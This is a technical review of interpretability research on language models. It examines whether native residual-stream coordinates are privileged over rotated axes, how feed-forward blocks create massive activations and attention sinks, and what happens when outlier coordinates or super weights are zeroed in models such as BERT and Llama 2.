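| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The advantage appeared at all four network depths that de Varda and colleagues checked. They tested eight targets at each depth, and the average gap was positive in all 32 cases and statistically significant in 28. The gap was significant for eight of the 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, and it seemed larger for irregular forms and agreement than for contrasts that depend only on sentence structure.

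The results from the 12 models are not fully independent, because every pair in the model comparison includes Pythia-160M and models from the same family share much of their training recipe. If we count each family once, six positive results out of six would occur by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 0.05% for 12 out of 12. The consistency is still hard to attribute to chance, because it recurs across several unrelated targets.

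In a separate test of how many coordinates it takes to predict a linguistic property, the team fitted a linear predictor for each property from all of a model's coordinates and measured the excess kurtosis of the predictor's weights. In every model, the weights had heavier tails in the native basis than after rotation, so a minority of coordinates carried an unusually large share of the prediction. The team concluded that the model itself reads each feature from a small subset of coordinates. But the predictor is not part of the model, and the model's own reading matrices may weight the coordinates differently. The team also suggested that using few coordinates reduces interference between features, but acknowledged that this is untested.

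### Distance from the best rotation

For every model and every target, the best rotation scored higher than the native basis. On the linguistic targets, the best rotation reached correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, while the native axes scored only 0.02 to 0.05 higher than random ones. A single rotation for all the linguistic tasks scored within 0.015 of a separate rotation for each. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from the best available.

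This ceiling is easy to reach for linguistic properties because the tasks contain only 23 labels and ratings in total, while even the narrowest models have 768 axes. A rotation can point one axis along the best direction for each property and leave more than 700 axes free. The ceiling therefore mainly measures whether a linear predictor can find these properties. A stream in which every coordinate had a clear meaning would still score below the ceiling if those meanings were not among the 23 that the team chose.

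The brain comparison is more demanding, because one rotation has to work for hundreds of voxels. When the team used all the voxels in the language areas, the random, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. The native basis therefore scores about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation found. The true fraction may be smaller, because the search could easily have missed a rotation that works better on new sentences. A rotation of 768 coordinates has almost 295,000 adjustable angles, and the team had only a few hundred sentences to fit them.

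### Growth during training

To find out when the advantage appears, the team examined 29 training checkpoints for five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they matched two models of the same size trained with different seeds and data orders.

Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, with a confidence interval of −0.001 to 0.007, so there may have been none. By the end of training, the advantage was 0.014, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.018, and it had increased in all five model sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or roughly 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing at the last stage.

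In the four larger sizes, the native, rotated and best alignment scores all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. In the two largest, a similarity score that ignores rotation kept rising throughout. The models' overall geometry became more alike, even though single axes matched less well than at the peak. The native axes still slowly gained an advantage over random ones.

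Most of the advantage therefore comes from training, not from the randomly initialized architecture. The team could not identify which part of training produces it, because they compared finished models and checkpoints saved during training without changing the optimizer. They suggest Adam as one possible source because it scales each weight's update separately.

They also propose a route through the feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that a hard task has few good solutions, so single units subject to such a function should recur across networks trained on that task. Their argument does not cover the coordinates of the residual stream, but a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few feed-forward neurons could respond as those neurons do. Nobody has yet tested whether the coordinates that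 recur across models are the ones that receive most of their input from a few neurons.

### Could a few large coordinates produce the gap?

A random rotation mixes every coordinate into every new axis. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, it distorts all the rotated axes but affects only one native axis. The native axes would then score better simply because the outlier is confined to one of them.

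This effect could be more than twice as large as the measured gap between models. Suppose 767 independent coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 20. The total variance is 767 + 400 = 1,167, so the outlier supplies about 34% of the variance of a typical rotated axis. If the outlier is unrelated to the target, correlations with the target shrink by a factor of √(767/1,167), or 0.81. A correlation of 0.27 would fall to about 0.22 on such an axis. The search for the best match could avoid some of this loss by selecting axes that contain little of the outlier.

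The remedy is to *standardize* each coordinate before rotating, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In their supplement, de Varda and colleagues report that they standardized both sets of units with statistics from the training sentences. They describe this step before the random rotations but do not say which they did first. They probably standardized first, because correlations do not depend on the scale of either variable, so standardizing after the rotation would not have changed them. Their public code should show the order.

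Standardization would remove the unequal variance but not every effect of extreme values. The team averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each sentence, leaving out the first token, and also the last when it was punctuation or a special marker. They excluded these tokens because their vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and "inflated our results". Massive activations at other tokens would have stayed in the averages.

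When the team required matching units to correlate positively, rather than accepting either sign, the native basis's advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal. They traced this to the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model, where all coordinates share a common direction with the same sign. Rotated axes can point either way along that direction but native axes cannot, so the stricter rule penalizes the native basis.

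Averaging over target units limits the influence of a few unusual targets. Even if six of 768 target coordinates matched perfectly in the native basis and scored only 0.25 after rotation, they would add just 0.006 to the average gap. The influence of a few source coordinates is not limited in this way, because many target units can match the same one. The average scores therefore don't show whether hundreds of ordinary coordinates each contribute a little or a small group accounts for most of the advantage. Repeating the analysis without the outlier dimensions, or counting how often each coordinate serves as a match, would help distinguish these possibilities.

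### Stronger alignment in vision networks

Khosla and colleagues found that axes recur between individual brains, between artificial networks with different architectures, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. According to de Varda and colleagues, native axes in these sensory systems lie much closer to the best rotation than they do in language models. They suggest that language may require the same vector to carry many kinds of information, which would make it harder for each kind to have its own axis.

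The difference may also reflect where the researchers measured. Many layers in vision networks apply a nonlinear function to every unit, so their axes have a special role even before training. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) demonstrated this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by rotating a layer of a trained image classifier just before its nonlinear function, freezing the rotated layer and retraining the layers after it. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they replaced the frozen layers with random ones. In the residual stream, by contrast, adjusting the surrounding weights cancels a rotation exactly.

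Separately trained networks may not have matching axes, even where axes matter. When Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two networks trained from different seeds, the average correlation barely changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. The correlation was lower than between two untrained networks in all but the narrowest networks. It rose considerably when the second network reused the first network's two earliest blocks unchanged. They compared trained networks with untrained networks rather than with rotated copies, so their result is compatible with a small advantage for native axes.

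In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 image classifiers to either match or avoid the axes of a reference network. Those trained to match were more accurate at every layer tested, which the team took as evidence that privileged axes come from nonlinear functions. However, their measure of alignment depends on how the whole population of neurons represents the images, as well as on the axes. The networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost accuracy because they also had to avoid a useful way of representing the images.

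Nonlinear functions cannot fully explain the effect, because some vision transformers show it in layer outputs that no such function acts on. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain responses to images from a model's coordinates, then refitted the prediction using only the coordinates with the largest weights. In some vision transformers, a small set of native coordinates predicted the responses better than the same number of randomly rotated axes, and as well as axes chosen to capture the most variance.

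Among models with the same transformer design, those trained on captioned or unlabeled images had more specialized coordinates than those trained to name the object in a picture. This agrees with the Pythia result that training creates most of the advantage. But the training methods differ in their data as well as their objectives, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, and it uses brain data from only one person.

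### Privileged directions and privileged coordinates

A direction can be meaningful without lying along a coordinate axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of word embeddings, where researchers can find a gender direction by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". Nothing pushes this direction to align with an axis. The paper uses "privileged basis" only for cases where features are under pressure to align with the axes, and notes that even then they often don't.

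Some recent work calls directions of this kind "privileged". In an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Guda removed the direction for the model's predicted next token from the residual stream, then ranked the remaining directions by how much the stream varied along them across prompts. The predicted token's direction was at an angle of about 84 to 87 degrees to the directions of greatest variation. These angles are closer to alignment than chance would produce, though Guda finds them strikingly close to perpendicular. High-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, and in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically lies within about one degree of a right angle to any given axis.

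Guda also changed these directions while models were generating text. Scrambling the few directions with the most variation altered the text at about the first new token on average, while scrambling 12 random directions took about 23 tokens to alter it. The size of the disturbance could explain part of this difference, since scrambling moves the stream further in directions where it varies more.

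These measurements would come out the same in any basis. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match, as in the symmetry argument, the direction of the predicted token and the directions of greatest variation rotate with the stream. The angles between them stay the same, and scrambling the corresponding directions has the same effect on the text. These directions therefore provide no evidence that the stored coordinates are special, however special the directions themselves are.

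A rotated copy of Pythia-160M would produce exactly the same text as the original, but it would get a slightly lower matching score, de Varda and colleagues' measure of how well a model's coordinates match those of other models.

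## How weights produce massive activations

The small advantage of native axes over rotated ones has no known source in the weights. Massive activations are easier to trace because only a few blocks create and cancel them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced this process in most detail for Llama 2 7B, where the feed-forward block in layer 2 creates the massive activations and the one in layer 31 cancels them.

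### Steering the first token

Each token in these models attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so every attention head gives it a weight of 1 on itself, whatever the text. Its queries and keys then make no difference. All that remains of the attention block is a fixed matrix M, which combines the value and output matrices of all the heads:

x → x + MN(x)

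According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map moves the first token toward a direction in the stream called the *trigger direction*. A fixed matrix generally maps unrelated vectors to different places, so the embeddings of nearly all tokens probably share some component that M amplifies. This would fit the few vocabulary items that do not spike in first position, most of which have embeddings close to their random starting values.

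Periods and line breaks later in a text reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Their embeddings point nearly along the vector of RMSNorm gains, so their vectors are longer than those of other tokens after the early normalization steps. In several early heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, regardless of what came before. The attention block therefore acts on it almost as it does on a first token.

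### A feed-forward block that squares its input

The feed-forward blocks of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a design called SwiGLU, which has two reading matrices instead of one. Let h be the normalized vector that the block reads. With the gains folded into the reading matrices, its squared length is d. Neuron i has one row of weights in each reading matrix, a "gate" row gᵢ and an "up" row uᵢ, and its value is

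zᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) (uᵢ·h), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Coordinate k of the output is then yₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢzᵢ, where W is the writing matrix, usually called the down-projection.

At spiking tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes the gate values little. Replacing SiLU(t) with t gives

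yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Wₖᵢ(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h) = hᵀUₖh, where Uₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢgᵢuᵢᵀ.

This is a quadratic form, so doubling h would quadruple the output. Since hᵀUₖh and hᵀUₖᵀh are the same number, the symmetric matrix Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2 can replace Uₖ. A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors s₁, …, s_d of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and the output becomes

yₖ ≈ λ₁(s₁·h)² + λ₂(s₂·h)² + … + λ_d(s_d·h)².

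For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and its eigenvector s is the trigger direction. Only that term matters. If θ is the angle between h and s, then s·h = √d·cos θ, because h has length √d, and so

yₖ ≈ λ·d·cos²θ.

(The preprint prints the last step as λ√d·cos θ, which leaves out the square.)

Because of the factor d, a block can produce very different outputs for two tokens. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so an ordinary token gets an output of about λ, while a perfectly aligned token gets λ·d. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096. If λ were 1, a token with a cosine of 0.79 would get the model's typical spike of 2,557, and an ordinary token would get about 1.

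A single neuron can produce the dominant eigenvalue. If neuron i supplies nearly all of Uₖ, the symmetric matrix has only two nonzero eigenvalues, Wₖᵢ(gᵢ·uᵢ ± |gᵢ||uᵢ|)/2. These are equal in size and opposite in sign when the gate and up rows are perpendicular, but when the rows are parallel, one is Wₖᵢ|gᵢ||uᵢ| and the other is zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the coordinates that spike have unusually large entries Wₖᵢ at certain neurons, whose gate and up rows point in nearly the same direction.

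They also computed the overall size of Uₖ for every coordinate in every feed-forward block. In the Llama models, it was exceptionally large only for the coordinates that spike, and only in the blocks that create or cancel the spikes. They did not publish the same comparison for Qwen.

### Coordinates that spike together

The trigger direction depends on a neuron's gate and up rows, which are the same for every output coordinate. The entries of W determine only how strongly each coordinate responds. When a token lines up with s, all the affected coordinates therefore spike at once, and for two of them, k and l,

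yₖ / yₗ = λₖ / λₗ = Wₖᵢ / Wₗᵢ.

The angle cancels, so the ratio hardly changes from token to token. If the two largest values in Llama 2 7B belong to the same token, the values at the weaker of the two spiking tokens are about 31% of those at the stronger one. By the formula, the weaker token's cosine with the trigger direction would then be about 55% of the stronger one's, since 0.55² is about 0.31.

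Several neurons can contribute to the spike and still give fixed ratios if their columns of W have the same pattern of weights. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this in five of the six models they examined, where two or three columns supplied most of the spike and each had its weight on the same few coordinates. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single column was enough.

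### What the middle layers read

Once a block has written the spike, residual connections carry it forward by adding each block's output to its input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested this by removing the residual connections from small networks. Large values still appeared in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

No block in the middle of the network reads the spike at its full size, however, because RMSNorm rescales the vector first. The rescaling gives these sizes, with signs and gains left out:

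| Llama 2 7B | Spike coordinates | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger token, in the stream | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Stronger token, normalized | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Weaker token, in the stream | 802 and 477 | 0.2 |
| Weaker token, normalized | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |

No normalized coordinate can exceed √d, which is 64 here. The two spike coordinates account for almost all of the vector's length, so the other coordinates shrink to nearly zero. The two tokens' vectors also become almost identical, although one token's spike is more than three times the size of the other's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that the vectors of spiking tokens point in varied directions before the block that creates the spike and in nearly the same direction after it.

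Other models show the same concentration. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that three coordinates in Pythia-410M held 99% of the spiking token's squared length by the end of training. In Qwen3-4B, the first token varies because the model has no special marker at the start of a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's vector still points in almost the same direction across texts once the spike has formed.

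### From spikes to attention sinks

An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying the token's normalized vector by the key matrix. For a spiking token in Llama 2 7B, only two columns of that matrix contribute noticeably, always in the same proportions, so the key is nearly the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions, although each head has 128.

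A fixed key is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. If the head's queries point toward the fixed key, the spiking token receives most of the attention and becomes an attention sink. For example, in a text of 100 tokens, a sink whose score is 7 higher than every other token's gets about 92% of the attention. Heads whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys do not develop a sink, even though their input includes the same spiking token.

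The sink token's value vector is also nearly constant. A head adds this vector to the stream in proportion to the attention it gives the token, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds almost the same vector each time. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described this effect in 2024 as an implicit bias term in the attention output.

Sinks can also exist without spikes. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues saw a sink in the attention block of the seventh layer, which runs before that layer's feed-forward block writes the spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models that kept their sinks after changes to normalization removed most of the spike.

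A sink can rely on several coordinates together. When McClendon and colleagues disabled spike coordinates one at a time in a partly trained Pythia-410M, attention to the sink fell by at most 0.015. Disabling the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

### Cancellation near the output

The block that cancels a spike reads the same nearly constant vector, so it can write a nearly constant correction. In Llama 2 7B, this block also has unusually large matrices Uₖ for the spike coordinates and acts as a second quadratic amplifier with the opposite sign. An attention block can also cancel a spike. In Qwen3 14B, the only canceling block is the last layer's attention block. At the first token, attention applies a fixed matrix, so a constant input produces a constant output.

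The cancellation is harder to explain when spikes differ in size. Normalization makes the two tokens in the table almost indistinguishable, yet the one with the larger spike needs a correction more than three times as large. A block could recover the spike's size from the small remaining coordinates, which after normalization are about three times larger at the token with the smaller spike, but nobody has shown that it does.

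Shi and colleagues report that large values appear again at the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain why. These values may be the corrections that cancel the massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, the canceling blocks that Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified are the feed-forward blocks of those two layers.

### One weight or a whole column

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the spikes to individual down-projection weights, which they call *super weights*. Their method needs only one pass through the model with one prompt. They look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input value gives the super weight's column, and the position of the extreme output value gives its row. They then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the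 large activations have mostly gone.

In Llama 2 7B, they found one super weight, in row 2533 and column 7890 of the second layer's down-projection. Row 2533 corresponds to one of the model's two spike coordinates. Mao and colleagues used the inputs of the same block to identify neurons 7890 and 10411 as the main sources of the spike. The super weight connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, so it is one of the large entries Wₖᵢ in the quadratic form.

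Yu and colleagues tested whether the super weight causes the spike by setting it to zero in the original Llama 7B. This cut the spike by 75% and ruined the model's text. The remaining quarter probably comes from other neurons that write to the same coordinate. The super weight is not the largest weight in the model, but a weight contributes Wₖᵢzᵢ to the coordinate, so a moderately large weight can contribute more than a larger one if its neuron's value zᵢ is extreme.

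The column is often a better unit of analysis than the single weight. Phi-3-mini has six super weights, the most that Yu and colleagues found in any model. They lie in the same three rows of two columns, so two neurons each write to the same three coordinates, as the explanation for the fixed ratios predicts. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, four neurons, each in a different layer, all write to coordinate 269.

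### One layer or several

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations emerge in a single layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, their main example). The normalization step before this layer's feed-forward block gives the first token a much longer output vector than other tokens, because more of that token's input vector lies on coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

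This first step is consistent with the derivation above, even though every normalized vector there has the same length. Shi and colleagues leave the gains in the normalization step, while the derivation folds them into the gate and up rows. A token whose vector grows longer in their description is better aligned with the trigger direction in the derivation.

To separate the two contributions, Shi and colleagues removed each component separately. Without the normalization step, the spike was much smaller but still lasted through the network. Without the feed-forward block, a spike still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. They concluded that the block is needed to maintain the spike. But an additive stream keeps a value unless something cancels it, so later blocks must have written opposite values. Some other component must also have produced the spike, which is hard to reconcile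 with a single source.

Different teams identify the same layers for some models but not for others. Layers in the table are numbered from 1. If Shi and colleagues also number from 1, as assumed here, their layers match the other teams' for Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Model | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
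| Mistral 7B | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | – | 7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 and 5 | – | 4 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3 and 5 | 2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 6 | 2 (a fine-tuned version) |

The largest disagreement concerns Llama 3.1 8B. Mao and colleagues studied a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its R1 model. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused a four-layer shift, because Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B before and after fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues also used a different criterion from Shi and colleagues. They looked for a feed-forward block whose output contains a value above 100, while Shi and colleagues looked for a jump in the length of the whole vector between consecutive layers. In Llama 3.1, that length keeps growing after the emergence layer, which makes it harder to place a single boundary.

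### What opens the gate

The sharpest dispute is over the approximation SiLU(t) ≈ t. Mao and colleagues tested it by comparing the gate values of all neurons at the first token before and after SiLU. If the approximation holds, the two lists of numbers should have a cosine similarity and a ratio of lengths close to 1:

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
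| DeepSeek-R1 8B (Llama version) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They concluded that only Llama 2 7B comes close, so the explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues holds for few models. The criticism is right about the approximation, but the quadratic growth does not depend on it. The scores are low because many neurons have negative gate values, which SiLU reduces to almost zero. Those neurons add almost nothing to the sum, but each neuron with a large positive gate value still contributes Wₖᵢ(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h). The matrix Uₖ should therefore include only these neurons.

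Mao and colleagues prove that as the value x of coordinate j in the block's input grows and the other coordinates stay fixed, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. The vector's entry for coordinate k is the sum of Wₖᵢgᵢⱼuᵢⱼ over the neurons i with positive gᵢⱼ.

They applied the theorem to a single input coordinate that, in their account, controls the spike, and called it the *massive activation gating channel*. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. In one text of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. They then fed random vectors with a few extreme entries into the block. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

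If the trigger direction lay close to a native axis, the term (s·h)² would be roughly x², and the quadratic amplifier would look like a gating channel. But a further experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that the channel is only part of the trigger. They overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured the attention sink in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of the attention, and this share stayed about the same when the coordinate was set to values as low as −2.5. The share fell to 46%, and the massive activations disappeared, only when the value was about −7.5 or lower.

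Setting the channel to zero therefore leaves the sink intact, although other tokens with values near zero do not become sinks. Either the rest of the first token's vector also points toward the trigger direction, or the sink does not depend on the spike. The first possibility would explain why only a strongly negative value removes the sink, since the channel would have to outweigh the other coordinates before the gate value turns negative and SiLU shuts the neuron off.

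### The same circuit after rotation

All these accounts describe the model in its native basis, but by the symmetry argument the mechanism works equally well in any other basis. If we apply a random rotation R to Llama 2 7B, the trigger direction becomes Rs and each neuron keeps its value. The stronger token's stream still has a length of about 3,040, but it is now spread over all 4,096 coordinates, which have a typical size of 48. After normalization, the token is still a nearly constant vector, but a dense one. The heads compute the same keys from it, and the same sinks appear.

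The rotated model has no super weight or gating channel, because rotation spreads the large entries, such as the one in column 7890, over many coordinates. The circuit therefore explains why a few tokens have such long vectors and why those vectors barely vary, but not why the columns that write the spike have most of their weight on two or three coordinates. SiLU gives the neurons special axes, but a neuron can write to the stream in any direction.

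The architecture does not determine which coordinates spike. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, and no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one copy. The three largest were coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in the default copy and 110, 345 and 27 in another. In every copy, however, the spikes fell on only a few coordinates.

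## What happens when outlier coordinates are disabled

A coordinate can hold very large values that the rest of the model hardly uses, so researchers test whether a model depends on its outlier coordinates by changing them and measuring how much worse the model performs. Performance often drops sharply, and in some models changing a single weight is enough to cause this. But setting a large coordinate to zero also changes the scale of all the other coordinates, so a sharp drop does not prove that the coordinate carried information about the text.

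### Forty-eight parameters in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the LayerNorm gains and biases for BERT-base's two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, in all 12 layers. This changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, about 0.00004%, and makes both coordinates exactly zero in every layer's output. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

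They ran each model on Wikipedia text with 15% of the tokens hidden. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token:

| Model | Full model | Random coordinates disabled | Worst outlier disabled | All outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 3.21 |
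| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 3.21 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.00 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

In BERT-base, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 10% to 1%. In RoBERTa it fell from 14% to 0.04%, and the model also began to replace unmasked words with nonsense.

The random coordinates match the outliers in number but not in size, so Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the 24 largest biases anywhere in BERT-base, together with their gains. This raised the loss to 3.42, while disabling the same number of parameters at the two outliers raised it to 4.53. Some of the largest biases probably belong to coordinates 308 and 381, which would weaken the comparison. The team concluded that the outliers matter because they are large and recur at the same coordinate across layers.

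Disabling the outliers in only the first layer or only the last layer had little effect. The loss grew as the team disabled them in more layers, working backwards from the last. BERT makes its predictions from the last layer's output, so most of the damage must come from the blocks that read these coordinates before that output.

The effect varied more in other architectures. Disabling two coordinates raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet, two other language models of about BERT's size. When the team stopped the feed-forward blocks in a 770-million-parameter GPT-2 model from writing to one coordinate, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Doing the same to six coordinates multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

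*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the BERT-base experiment on models fine-tuned for specific tasks. One task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over five fine-tuning runs, disabling both outliers reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random coordinates left it at 84.5%. The team also found two outliers in a vision transformer. Disabling both reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 kinds of object, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a test with ten.

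Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate with unusual weights as an outlier only if disabling it does at least five times as much damage as disabling an ordinary coordinate. Because this definition excludes harmless coordinates, we can't use their results to estimate how often large coordinates are harmless.

### Why zeroing a large coordinate changes all the others

Suppose a token's vector has four coordinates, (100, 1, −1, 1). RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, which is about 50, so the next block receives (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02). If we set the first coordinate to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and the block receives (0, 1.15, −1.15, 1.15). The other three inputs are now about 58 times larger than before, which puts them outside the range the block received in training.

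In general, let a be the large coordinate and S the sum of the squares of all the others. Setting a to zero multiplies the others by

√(1 + a²/S).

| What we set to zero | Factor by which the other coordinates grow |
|---|---|
| One ordinary coordinate out of 768 | 1.0007 |
| One coordinate out of 768 that is 20 times the typical size | 1.23 |
| One coordinate out of 768 that is 100 times the typical size | 3.7 |
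| Both spikes at the first token of Llama 2 7B, if the other coordinates have a typical size of 0.5 | 93 |

Controls that disable random coordinates cannot reveal this effect, because removing an ordinary coordinate barely changes the vector's length. The effect is much stronger for massive activations than for the milder outlier dimensions. In BERT, removing a coordinate 20 times the typical size would enlarge the others by about a quarter at the next LayerNorm, which may or may not be enough to cause serious errors.

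Replacing the coordinate with its average value avoids most of the problem, because the vector keeps nearly the same length. Suppose the first coordinate varies between 95 and 105 across texts, averages 100, and is 105 in the current text. Setting it to 100 changes the other normalized values only from 0.019 to 0.020. Later blocks still receive the coordinate's average, but not its variation from text to text. If the model still works, it does not depend on that variation. If it also fails when the coordinate is set to zero, it depends on the coordinate being large.

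BERT's LayerNorm would allow a similar test, because setting only the gain to zero would leave the bias as a constant. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias to zero, which removed both the constant and the variation.

### Massive activations as constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues compared setting the massive activations in Llama 2 to zero with setting them to their average values over 100 texts. They made this change once, in the layer where the activations first appear, and let the model continue as usual. They then measured perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 40%.

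| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting an equal number of typical activations to zero did no harm. Perplexity followed the same pattern on WikiText and two other text collections. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as fixed biases, which are constants the model adds regardless of the input.

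The infinite perplexity suggests that the model did more than lose information. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Unless the calculation overflowed, a higher perplexity means that the model made confident wrong predictions. It could easily do so if its later blocks received inputs far outside their usual range.

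The average works partly because normalization gives spikes of different sizes almost the same value. Any information stored in a spike's exact size would therefore be hard to read.

We cannot determine which effect of the constant matters by setting the spikes to their average. Setting the spikes to zero enlarges the first token's other coordinates and removes the fixed key and value that attention sinks rely on. To separate these effects, one could set the spikes to zero but still divide by the original vector's length. The first token's key would then be almost zero, and so would its attention score. In Llama 2 7B, the scores of ordinary tokens tend to be negative after the spikes appear, so a score near zero might preserve part of the sink.

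Vision transformers gave similar results. In a large CLIP model, setting the two largest activations to zero significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while setting them to their averages had a negligible effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested four sizes of DINOv2 with extra register tokens, replacing every register's whole vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the registers also passed on little information about the particular image.

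### Removing a single weight

Yu and colleagues found that setting one super weight to zero could ruin a model's text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models, using the positions that the earlier paper had published. The accuracy figures come from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four answers each:

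| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09; 47,951 | 60.6%; 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59; 42,024 | 73.3%; 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48; 3,543 | 81.9%; 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08; infinite | 80.3%; 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44; infinite | 80.8%; 25.1% |

OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly despite its very high perplexity. The test only requires the model to assign a higher probability to the right answer than to three wrong ones, which is possible even when the model can no longer predict text. Studies that report only multiple-choice accuracy can therefore underestimate the damage.

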